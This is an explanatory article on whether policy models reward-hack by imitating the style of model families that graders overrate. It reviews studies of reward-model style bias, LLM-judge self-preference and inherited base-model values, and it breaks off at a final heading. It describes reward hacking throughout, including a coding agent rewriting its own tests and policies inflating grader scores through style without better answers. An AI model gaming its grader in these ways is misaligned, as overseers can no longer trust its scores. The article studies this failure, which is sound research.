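# Imitating a favored model's style as a form of reward hacking

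## Reward models, distillation and the question at issue

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training relies on a grader, a second model that reads an answer and returns a score or a verdict, because a training run produces more answers than people could rate. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and training changes it in whatever way raises the grader's score.

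That arrangement is only as good as the grader, and graders may favor certain styles. Each developer's line of models, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or GPT, is a family that can have its own habits of wording and layout. If a grader gives higher scores to text with one family's habits, a policy could gain reward by adopting them without improving its answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) raised this concern about reward models. It tested graders but did not examine how far training passes their biases on to a policy, so much of the argument needs support from other sources.

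### How a grader comes by its scores

One kind of grader is the reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers fit it to pairwise preferences: someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, many thousands of times over. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. In that model the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

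P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula puts A's chance of winning at σ(1), about 73%. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient nearly three times as large. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a reward of 1.5 means little except in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

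The formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so a reward model can learn to reward style instead of quality. Suppose one model family's answers win 73% of their comparisons because they are more often correct. A reward model could match that record by checking correctness. It could also match the overall win rate by adding one point to any answer that reads like the family's text, right or wrong. Checking correctness would fit the individual pairs better, but it is often much harder to learn. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may come to rely on stylistic signatures in roughly this way, since language models write so much of the preference data.

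An LLM judge grades answers without being fitted to preferences. The developer prompts a general language model with instructions, a question and two answers and asks which is better, or supplies one answer and a rubric (a written list of what a good answer needs) and asks for a score. The developer can use the verdicts to label pairs for later training, or use the score directly as the reward. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more and one from a capable AI model at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Bias matters more for the present question because noise, unlike bias, tends to average out over a long training run.

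Developers write warnings about some of these biases into the judge's prompt. A widely used prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It doesn't warn against favoring an answer just because it sounds like a particular model.

### What training does with text and scores

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects the teacher's answers and, without scoring them, trains the student to give a high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss counts every token, so the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's stock opening phrases as much as its facts.

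Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the same kind of pairs used to train a reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer y, and β sets how close the policy stays to the reference. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during this training, so both answers in a pair can come from other models.

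In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, the method is called rejection sampling.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually train the policy to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. When β is small, even a slight bias in the grader can change the policy's writing a lot.

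### Reward hacking, style and content

A grader's score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, which developers cannot measure directly. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits the difference between the score and the actual quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective through omissions or artifacts in the measurement, without improving the intended outcome. The term covers serious cases, such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests its program has to pass, and milder ones, such as a chat model that pads its answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the amplification of surface features, such as length, politeness and formatting, the most common form. Imitating the style of a favored model family would belong with these milder cases.

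Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in expected bias during training while expected true quality stays level or falls. If a policy's average score rises from 6 to 7 entirely because of bias, the run counts as reward hacking. If 0.6 points come from better answers and 0.4 from a style the judge overrates, the run does not meet this definition, even though 40% of the apparent progress is not real improvement. The term "style-driven reward gain" covers the part of a rise in reward that comes from style rather than better content, regardless of how quality changes.

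Style means the features of an answer that can change while its content stays the same. Here is an answer to the question of why road crews put salt on ice:

Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice on a salted road melts even a few degrees below freezing, though not in severe cold.

And here is the same answer in another style:

> Great question! Salt lowers the freezing point of water, which means:
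> - ice on a salted road melts, even a few degrees below freezing
> - in severe cold, though, the trick stops working

Both make the same three claims, so a grader that consistently scored one above the other would be responding to tone and layout. (Lambert separates the two and calls layout "format"; here style includes both.) A model family's style is usually less obvious than this. It may consist of small preferences in word choice throughout the text, which no single phrase reveals.

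Style and content can't be cleanly separated. Lambert objects to the old dismissal of preference training as "just style transfer", arguing that style is bound up with what the information is. A nervous beginner may follow a list more easily than a paragraph. Writing out every step of a calculation is a stylistic habit, but it also gives the reader steps to check.

### The argument in four premises

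The claim that policies hack their reward by imitating a favored family needs four things to be true.

1. At equal quality, graders score some families' style higher.
2. Training moves the policy toward that style.
3. The resulting gain in reward is not a gain in quality.
4. Ordinary evaluation does not reveal this.

The most important condition in premise 1 is that the answers are of equal quality, because a grader that scores GPT's answers above those of a much weaker model may be right. The premise fails if the score difference disappears when the answers are equally correct, complete and useful, or if rewriting an answer in another family's style doesn't change its score. Graders don't all have to favor the same family, since one grader's preference is enough to cause problems for the policies trained against it.

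Premise 2 could fail even with a badly biased grader. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection use the policy's own answers, so the grader cannot reward a style that never appears in them. The KL penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point. If correctness or length affects the score far more than a family's phrasing does, training could leave the phrasing mostly unchanged. The premise is false if policies trained against a biased grader end up no closer to the favored style than policies trained against an unbiased one.

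Premise 3, that the extra reward reflects no gain in quality, does not follow from the first two. Even if the grader over-rewards a style at equal quality and the policy adopts that style, training may also change the policy in other ways. A policy that picks up the manner of a careful model may also pick up some of the care, and the new manner may serve readers better even where the facts are the same. Premise 3 is false if the whole gain also appears on a measure of quality that does not depend on the grader, such as checkable answers or the judgment of people who use the text. If only part of the gain appears there, premise 3 is partly true, and evaluators have to estimate how much of the gain is real.

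Premise 4 concerns what developers would notice. Testing on held-out prompts is the standard defense against overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples. It does not help here because, as Lambert explains, an over-optimized policy also scores higher on new prompts, but the score was the wrong thing to raise. Win rates from an LLM judge do not help either if the judge shares the grader's bias. A grader's good benchmark result is also limited evidence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers on which developers test a grader, from the policy-induced distribution, the answers a policy writes after training against that grader. A grader can rank the fixed set well while the policy moves toward text that the set hardly contains. Premise 4 is false if routine checks catch the problem, for instance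 because developers regularly see reward climb while test accuracy and blind human ratings stay flat.

If only premises 1 and 2 hold, policies drift toward a house style, and it is an open question whether that matters. If premise 3 also holds, the drift is reward hacking. Premise 4 determines whether the problem is a nuisance that a competent team fixes in a week or one that ends up in released models and leaderboards.

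### Two routes to a borrowed style

A policy can come to write like another model family in two ways. Its developers can train it on that family's text, or a grader can reward it for answers that happen to resemble that text, even if the policy never trained on it. Training on the text is not reward hacking by itself, because it involves no reward. It becomes relevant when a grader that favors the family's style later scores the policy, which then starts with an advantage that doesn't come from better answers.

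Many pipelines use both routes, often in sequence, with fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers followed by preference training and then reinforcement learning. Some steps combine the two. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, consists of answers from various models with ratings from a frontier model, so DPO on that data trains a model to imitate other models' text, and the judge's ratings determine which text it imitates. Lambert expects the chosen answers in such data to lean slightly toward the judge's own family, or toward strong models that write like the judge. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which are not Qwen models, had preference training in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a small Qwen model wrote the rejected ones. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probability for each token serves as the feedback, so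 the reward is resemblance to the teacher.

A trained policy that sounds like Qwen is weak evidence of reward hacking, because it may have sounded like Qwen before any grader scored it. To attribute the style to the grader, researchers need to compare the policy before and after training against that grader. Preferably, they would also do a second run from the same starting point with a grader that doesn't favor Qwen's style.

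## Do reward models score some model families higher?

Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a given model, regardless of who wrote it, using the probability that the model assigns to the text. They then checked whether more typical answers received higher rewards. Comparing the average reward for each family's answers would not settle premise 1, because some families write better answers than others.

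### Measuring how typical an answer is

Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to an answer's tokens yields the answer's log-likelihood, a negative number that gets closer to zero as the text becomes more predictable. Fein and colleagues divide it by the length of the answer in bytes, because models cut text into tokens differently and a per-token average would not be comparable between them:

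s_m(y | x) = (1 / bytes(y)) × Σ log P_m(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and m the model. A high value doesn't yet mean that the answer sounds like model m, since plain, common phrasing is predictable to every model. So the next step subtracts the median of the same quantity over a panel of other models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

If Δs_m is positive, the text is more likely under model m than under a typical member of the panel. The model-style reward sensitivity is the Spearman correlation between Δs_m and the reward, which compares only the order of the answers on each measure.

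Here is a small invented case. Model m gives a 400-byte answer a log-likelihood of −200, or −0.50 per byte. Three other models give it −0.58, −0.60 and −0.66 per byte. Their median is −0.60, so Δs_m is +0.10. Suppose four more answers come out as follows:

| Answer | Δs_m | Rank | Reward | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| B | +0.04 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| C | +0.01 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
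| D | −0.03 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| E | −0.06 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 |

The ranks differ by one for four answers and agree for the fifth, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. A real reward model with a correlation that high would be scoring answers mostly on their resemblance to model m.

Δs_m is closely related to the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, but it is measured per byte and against a panel. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that this log-ratio can serve as a reward. Training the first model on that reward with a suitable KL penalty would ideally produce the second model. A positive correlation therefore means that the reward overlaps a little with a reward for becoming model m.

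### What Fein and colleagues found

They tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline, but start from different base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B (8B means 8 billion parameters). The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI and is also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model.

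Fein and colleagues computed the likelihoods with ten language models: three from the Gemma family, three from Llama and four from Qwen. They took 2,400 prompts from a public preference dataset built on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each prompt had a chosen and a rejected answer, which gave 4,800 answers from a pool of 24 models.

The correlations were small. Their average absolute value across the ten language models ranged from 0.08 for the Allen Institute's reward model to 0.12 for the smallest Skywork model. Squaring a correlation of 0.1 suggests that style sensitivity accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the more typical of two random answers gets the higher reward about 53% of the time.

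The average hides some larger values:

| Text typical of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
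| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.02 to ±0.03, so the entries closest to zero can't be reliably distinguished from zero. The largest entry in each column corresponds to 5% to 14% of the variation in reward ranks. At the table's highest value, 0.37, the more typical of two random answers would get the higher reward about 63% of the time.

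The correlations stayed significant when Fein and colleagues used an ordinary Pearson correlation, replaced the median with the mean, measured length in tokens or characters, or used smaller panels, including one without Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that a linear classifier could partly recover style from the reward models' internal activations, scoring between 0.66 and 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, they consider the bias too entangled with content for a simple linear correction. The cause of the correlations remains an open question.

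### A preference for one model, whatever the base

All five reward models in the table score text typical of Qwen2.5-7B higher, including the two with a Llama base and the one related to neither family. The table doesn't support the idea that reward models score text from their own family higher. Skywork-Qwen-8B has a correlation of only 0.06 with its own base, Qwen3-8B, and 0.17 with Llama-3.1-8B. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B has a slightly negative correlation with its base.

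In these results, a reward model's base is a poor guide to the styles it favors. Across the ten language models, the values for Skywork-Llama-8B correlate at 0.92 with those for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which has a different base but the same training pipeline. They correlate at only 0.54 with those for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which has the same Llama base but a different mix of training data. A shared pipeline doesn't explain everything either, since the values for AllenAI-Llama-8B correlate at 0.87 with those for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Each of these correlations is based on only ten points.

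Model family may be the wrong unit of comparison. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B belong to the same generation of the same family, yet every reward model has a positive correlation with the 7B model and a negative correlation with the 0.5B model (though for Skywork-Qwen-8B the negative value is within the noise). The Skywork models also favor Llama-3.1 and disfavor both Llama-2 models. If a recognizable Qwen or Llama style were raising the rewards, one would expect models in the same family to have more similar results.

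Model strength is an obvious alternative explanation. A stronger model assigns higher probability to a correct derivation or an accurate fact than a weaker model does. Text that is unusually likely under Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a panel that includes several weaker models, could therefore be better. The 0.5B model's result would then be negative because text that is unusually likely under it is often worse.

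Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma-2-9B is capable relative to this panel, yet its correlations are negative for four of the five reward models, though one is barely below zero. Gemma-3-12B's correlations are close to zero almost everywhere. Qwen3-8B is newer and slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, but its correlations are much smaller in most columns.

The DeBERTa reward model's preference for Qwen2.5-7B text fits neither account well. Fein and colleagues measured its accuracy at 26% on the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where guessing gets about 25%. It also picked the correct one of two answers to grade-school math problems only half the time, so the quality of the text is unlikely to explain the preference. The model also can't have learned Qwen2.5's style from its training data, because it came out in 2023 and Qwen2.5 came out in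 September 2024. It may be responding to a more general style, such as that of a fluent and thorough assistant, which Qwen2.5-7B shares with earlier models.

### Why the correlation does not settle premise 1

Premise 1 concerns answers of equal quality, but this design doesn't hold quality equal across the 4,800 answers. They come from 24 models of different abilities, and each prompt has one answer that a grader preferred to the other. Even a perfect reward model that ignored style would produce positive correlations for any model whose likelihoods track quality. Fein and colleagues interpret a significant correlation as contamination of the reward by style, but the measure doesn't separate style from the quality that goes along with it. The correlation is at most a rough upper limit on style bias, and it could understate that bias if a quality difference pulled in the opposite direction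 and partly canceled it.

A separate problem is that the correlation ranks all 4,800 answers together, although rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives high scores to answers about programming, and Qwen2.5-7B predicts code well, the rewards will correlate with how well Qwen2.5-7B predicts the answers, even if style doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same programming question.

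Fein and colleagues raise this objection in their work on length bias. They tested another group's length correction on sets of 64 answers per prompt. It cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation within a prompt stayed above 0.1. The comparison within a prompt is what matters for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. The same data would allow a stricter test of style, because each prompt has two answers. One could check whether the answer more typical of Qwen2.5-7B gets the higher reward in each pair, separately for pairs where that answer was chosen and pairs where it was rejected.

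Length could also explain part of the pattern. On RewardBench 2, all five reward models tend to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Dividing the log-likelihood by bytes puts long and short answers on one scale, but the result would still depend on length if Qwen2.5-7B's lead over the panel grows as answers get longer.

The panel does not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Computing Δs_m requires the probability that a model assigns to text someone else wrote, and Fein and colleagues did not have access to those probabilities for either company's models. They think it plausible that reward models are sensitive to those styles as well, since text from both companies' models is common in preference data. If Qwen2.5-7B writes more like GPT than the other nine models do, a preference for GPT's style would appear in the table as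 a preference for Qwen's, and researchers can't rule this out with open models alone.

### Comparing reward models on the same answers

Malik and colleagues worked around the quality problem in an appendix to RewardBench 2. They had eight models answer 977 chat prompts and many reward models score every answer. Because raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, they used each reward model's scores to rank the answers to each prompt from first to eighth. They then averaged each answering model's ranks under each reward model, and grouped the reward models by base: Llama, Qwen, or Tulu, the Allen Institute's own line of Llama-derived models.

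Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, higher than other reward models ranked the same answers. Suppose Qwen-based reward models place Qwen's answers third on average, while Llama-based reward models place them fourth. Both are ranking the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't account for the gap. The difference was statistically significant and appeared in all three groups, but they call it slight.

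This is the best evidence that reward models favor their own model family, but differences in skill could also explain it. In the same study, the best reward models on a Qwen2.5-7B base reached 72% on math, while one on a Llama base ten times as large reached 70%. A Qwen-based reward model might rank Qwen's correct solutions higher because it can tell that they are correct and a Llama-based one can't. The chat prompts make this explanation less likely than math prompts would. Testing it would require answers whose correctness is already known.

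The design also helps show whether the lean comes from a reward model's base model or from the preference data used to fit it. The Allen Institute trained reward models on several bases with two datasets, separately and combined. One was the Tulu mix, with about 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o picked the better answer, and the other was an earlier Skywork mix of about 80,000 pairs. If the lean came only from the data, it should disappear among reward models with the same data and different bases, but it didn't.

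The reward models' training data also affected the rankings. Reward models fitted to the Tulu mix ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models fitted to the Skywork mix did. Malik and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the Tulu mix contains answers from an early version of Tulu and also served as the DPO data for a later one. The second fact alone would be enough to explain the result, since a model trained to satisfy a set of preferences should score well with a reward model fitted to the same preferences, even if that reward model has never learned Tulu's style.

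The same subtraction applied to the correlations from Fein and colleagues shows no lean toward a reward model's own base family. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B are the best pair to compare, since they differ mainly in their base model. The Llama-based reward model has the higher correlation by 0.02 both for text typical of Llama-3.1-8B (0.19 against 0.17) and for text typical of Qwen3-8B (0.08 against 0.06), so subtracting one difference from the other leaves zero. Each difference is also within the margin of error.

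The results don't strictly conflict. Malik and colleagues averaged over many reward models, which makes a slight effect easier to detect, while this comparison uses a single pair. They also ranked answers that the models had written, and an answer can be likely under a model without being the sort it would produce. Still, neither study found that reward models strongly prefer their own lineage.

### What the base model passes on

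Asking a question with no right answer is a more direct way to hold quality fixed. Christian and colleagues did this with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply, which gives a complete ranking of one-word answers. In earlier work, the same group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

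The new study measured the pattern with two word lists from psychology. One covers "agency", meaning individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and the other covers "communion", meaning relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". The study used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect a preference and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The effect was medium-sized, with the groups differing by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

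Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the chat models that underlie such reward models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, when they compared the probabilities each gave to these words. The difference was already present in the pretrained versions, before instruction tuning. At least part of a reward model's preferences can therefore come from its base model.

These differences are in values rather than style, and single words leave little room for rhythm or layout. However, Christian and colleagues found that a formatting habit separated the two chat models on this question about as strongly as any word did. They compared the models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens that either model would plausibly use. The token most distinctive of Llama was "Freedom", and the one most distinctive of Gemma was the double asterisk that opens bold text in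 Markdown, ahead of "Love". The comparison covers only the chat models, and whether reward models inherit that habit along with the values is an open question.

### How much preference data changes it

To see how long an inherited preference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two chat models, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through, when it stopped shrinking. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it.

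That threshold isn't reliable. Qwen-based reward models favored communion words even more than Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either the Gemma-based or the Llama-based models. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap between Gemma and Llama after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's biases.

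It is unclear how far this applies to style. Christian and colleagues believe that preference training handles style and tone well, and that values are harder to shift because pretraining involves so much more text. If they're right, an inherited preference for the base model's phrasing should fade sooner than the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" did, though they did not test this. Preference data can also introduce new stylistic biases, which may replace those inherited from the base model.

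Evidence for the influence of the data comes from *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning without running it. *PoEM* measures how well a weighted sum of other reward models' scores can reproduce the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (called Skywork-Llama-8B above). It considers only differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

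Five smaller reward models from the target's series, Skywork, together explained 87% of the variance in the target's scores. Three had Qwen3 bases and two had Llama-3.2 bases, and all five were trained on the same preference data as the target. Nine reward models from other groups, some as large as the target, together explained 55%. The best of the five Skywork models explained 84% alone, and the best of the other nine explained 43%.

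So reward models with the same data agree closely, even though most of them have a different base from the target, which fits the near-identical columns for Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B in the table. However, this isn't clear evidence about style. Two of the five smaller models are also relatives of the target, and all five are better graders than most of the nine. They score between 61 and 76 on RewardBench 2, compared with 26 to 58 for the four outside models the benchmark lists. Good graders should agree more simply because they are right more often. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested only one target and compared total scores, of which style is a small part.

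On balance, this evidence suggests that the base model slightly biases a reward model, but the preference data has more influence on its overall preferences. This matters when researchers pick a second grader to check whether the first one caused a policy's change of style. Replacing a Llama-based reward model with a Qwen-based one from the same series would probably not be enough. For Qwen2.5-7B's style, none of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would be a suitable second grader.

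## When does a judge's preference for related answers reflect quality?

An LLM judge can also write answers, so researchers can check whether it overrates its own. Much of the evidence that graders favor certain authors comes from such checks. This evidence supports premise 1, that graders score some model families' style higher at equal quality, only if the judge is responding to style rather than to better answers.

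### Self, family and familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good ones. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user before giving its list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own.

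Family preference is a judge model's tendency to favor answers from related models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues found in *Play Favorites* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated answers from two older Claude models higher than human scores warranted.

A judge may also prefer text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is exp(−average log-probability per token) and is low for predictable text. Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity even when it had written neither answer.

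A judge's preference based on authorship and its preference for predictable text often favor the same answer, because a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. A policy from another developer can't change who wrote its answers, so it would gain nothing from a preference based only on authorship, but it could learn to write text that is predictable to the judge.

### The 2024 finding

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favor text because they recognize it as their own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In one test the model picked the better summary, and in another it picked the one it thought it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

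These pairs had no human quality ratings, but each model had judged the other's summaries against its own. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 55% chance of being better than GPT-4's. These figures add up to 115%, but they would add up to 100% if the two judges agreed about quality. The real figures also added up to more than 100%, so better writing by one model can't fully explain the preferences.

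Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. The researchers also labeled each summary with its source and swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

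However, reversing the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Averaging over both orders removes position bias, but Llama 2 reversed itself so often that its choices are still weak evidence about the summaries.

### Are the judge's answers simply better?

A strong model may often prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The main measures used only pairs with exactly one correct answer.

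A judge's vote for its own answer is justified when that answer is the correct one. On the math problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were justified. In the pairs where its own answer was wrong, it still voted for itself 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs and its own answer is correct in 960. If it votes for itself in all 960, and also in 34 of the other 40, then 96.6% of its votes for itself are justified, but it still votes for itself in 85% of the cases where it is wrong. On the math and multiple-choice questions, stronger models tended to have higher rates on both measures.

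So most self-preference in strong models was justified on these tasks. But Chen and colleagues dropped the pairs that matter most for premise 1, those with two correct answers, because a judge could only choose between them on style. A judge could strongly favor its own phrasing in those pairs without affecting either percentage.

Nor does an 86% rate of siding with its own mistakes prove favoritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell that someone else's solution is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the competing answer, and asked the judge again. Only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer counts as self-preference:

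excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the earlier methods remained. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, but the excess was 0.3 percentage points. The larger Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points, and Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 19.

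The evidence for self-preference held up worst in summarization. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less probability than it gave other models' inferior summaries, the reverse of self-preference. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 judged both summaries worse than the same competitor's, but one may have been slightly worse and the other much worse. Still, the summaries are no longer good evidence that GPT-4 favored its own work.

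The control isolates the effect of authorship, so it can miss a preference for style. If a judge likes a style that the replacement answer shares, both answers get the same bonus and the subtraction removes it. A small excess therefore doesn't rule out a style preference that a policy could exploit by imitation.

### Comparing judges with people

Open-ended answers can't be checked like math problems, so other methods use human or third-party ratings to measure quality. Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers measure bias as the difference between these rates, which was 0.52 for GPT-4, the highest of the eight judges.

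That number is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 won 88% of the votes in this sample and individual votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better every time and the other 12% of votes were mistakes. A perfect judge would then agree with every vote for GPT-4 and none of the others, which gives the maximum bias of 1.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts "gold" scores, which stand in for true quality, from the scores a judge gives its own answers, so that a judge doesn't appear biased just because its answers are better. However, a judge that overrates all answers would also appear biased by this measure.

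Spiliopoulou and colleagues dealt with both problems by fitting a regression:

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

The baseline accounts for how generously a judge scores answers in general, and β measures how closely its scores follow human ratings. The judge's preference for its own answers is γ, and its preference for answers from other models in its family is λ. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and a baseline of zero, the judge would give an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.4 if an unrelated model wrote it, and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

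This method was applied to 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained people rated each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and both the GPT and Claude families favored answers from other models in the same family. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, but a self-preference of around 0.02 was comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Controlling for length made almost no difference.

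If human ratings miss some real differences in quality, part of those differences ends up in the regression's γ and λ. The method also assumes that judges and people share any other biases, such as a taste for a certain style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a style that only the judge likes would be counted as self-preference. For premise 1, that would be a finding rather than an error, but the regression can't separate it from the other causes that affect γ and λ.

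### Does familiarity explain it?

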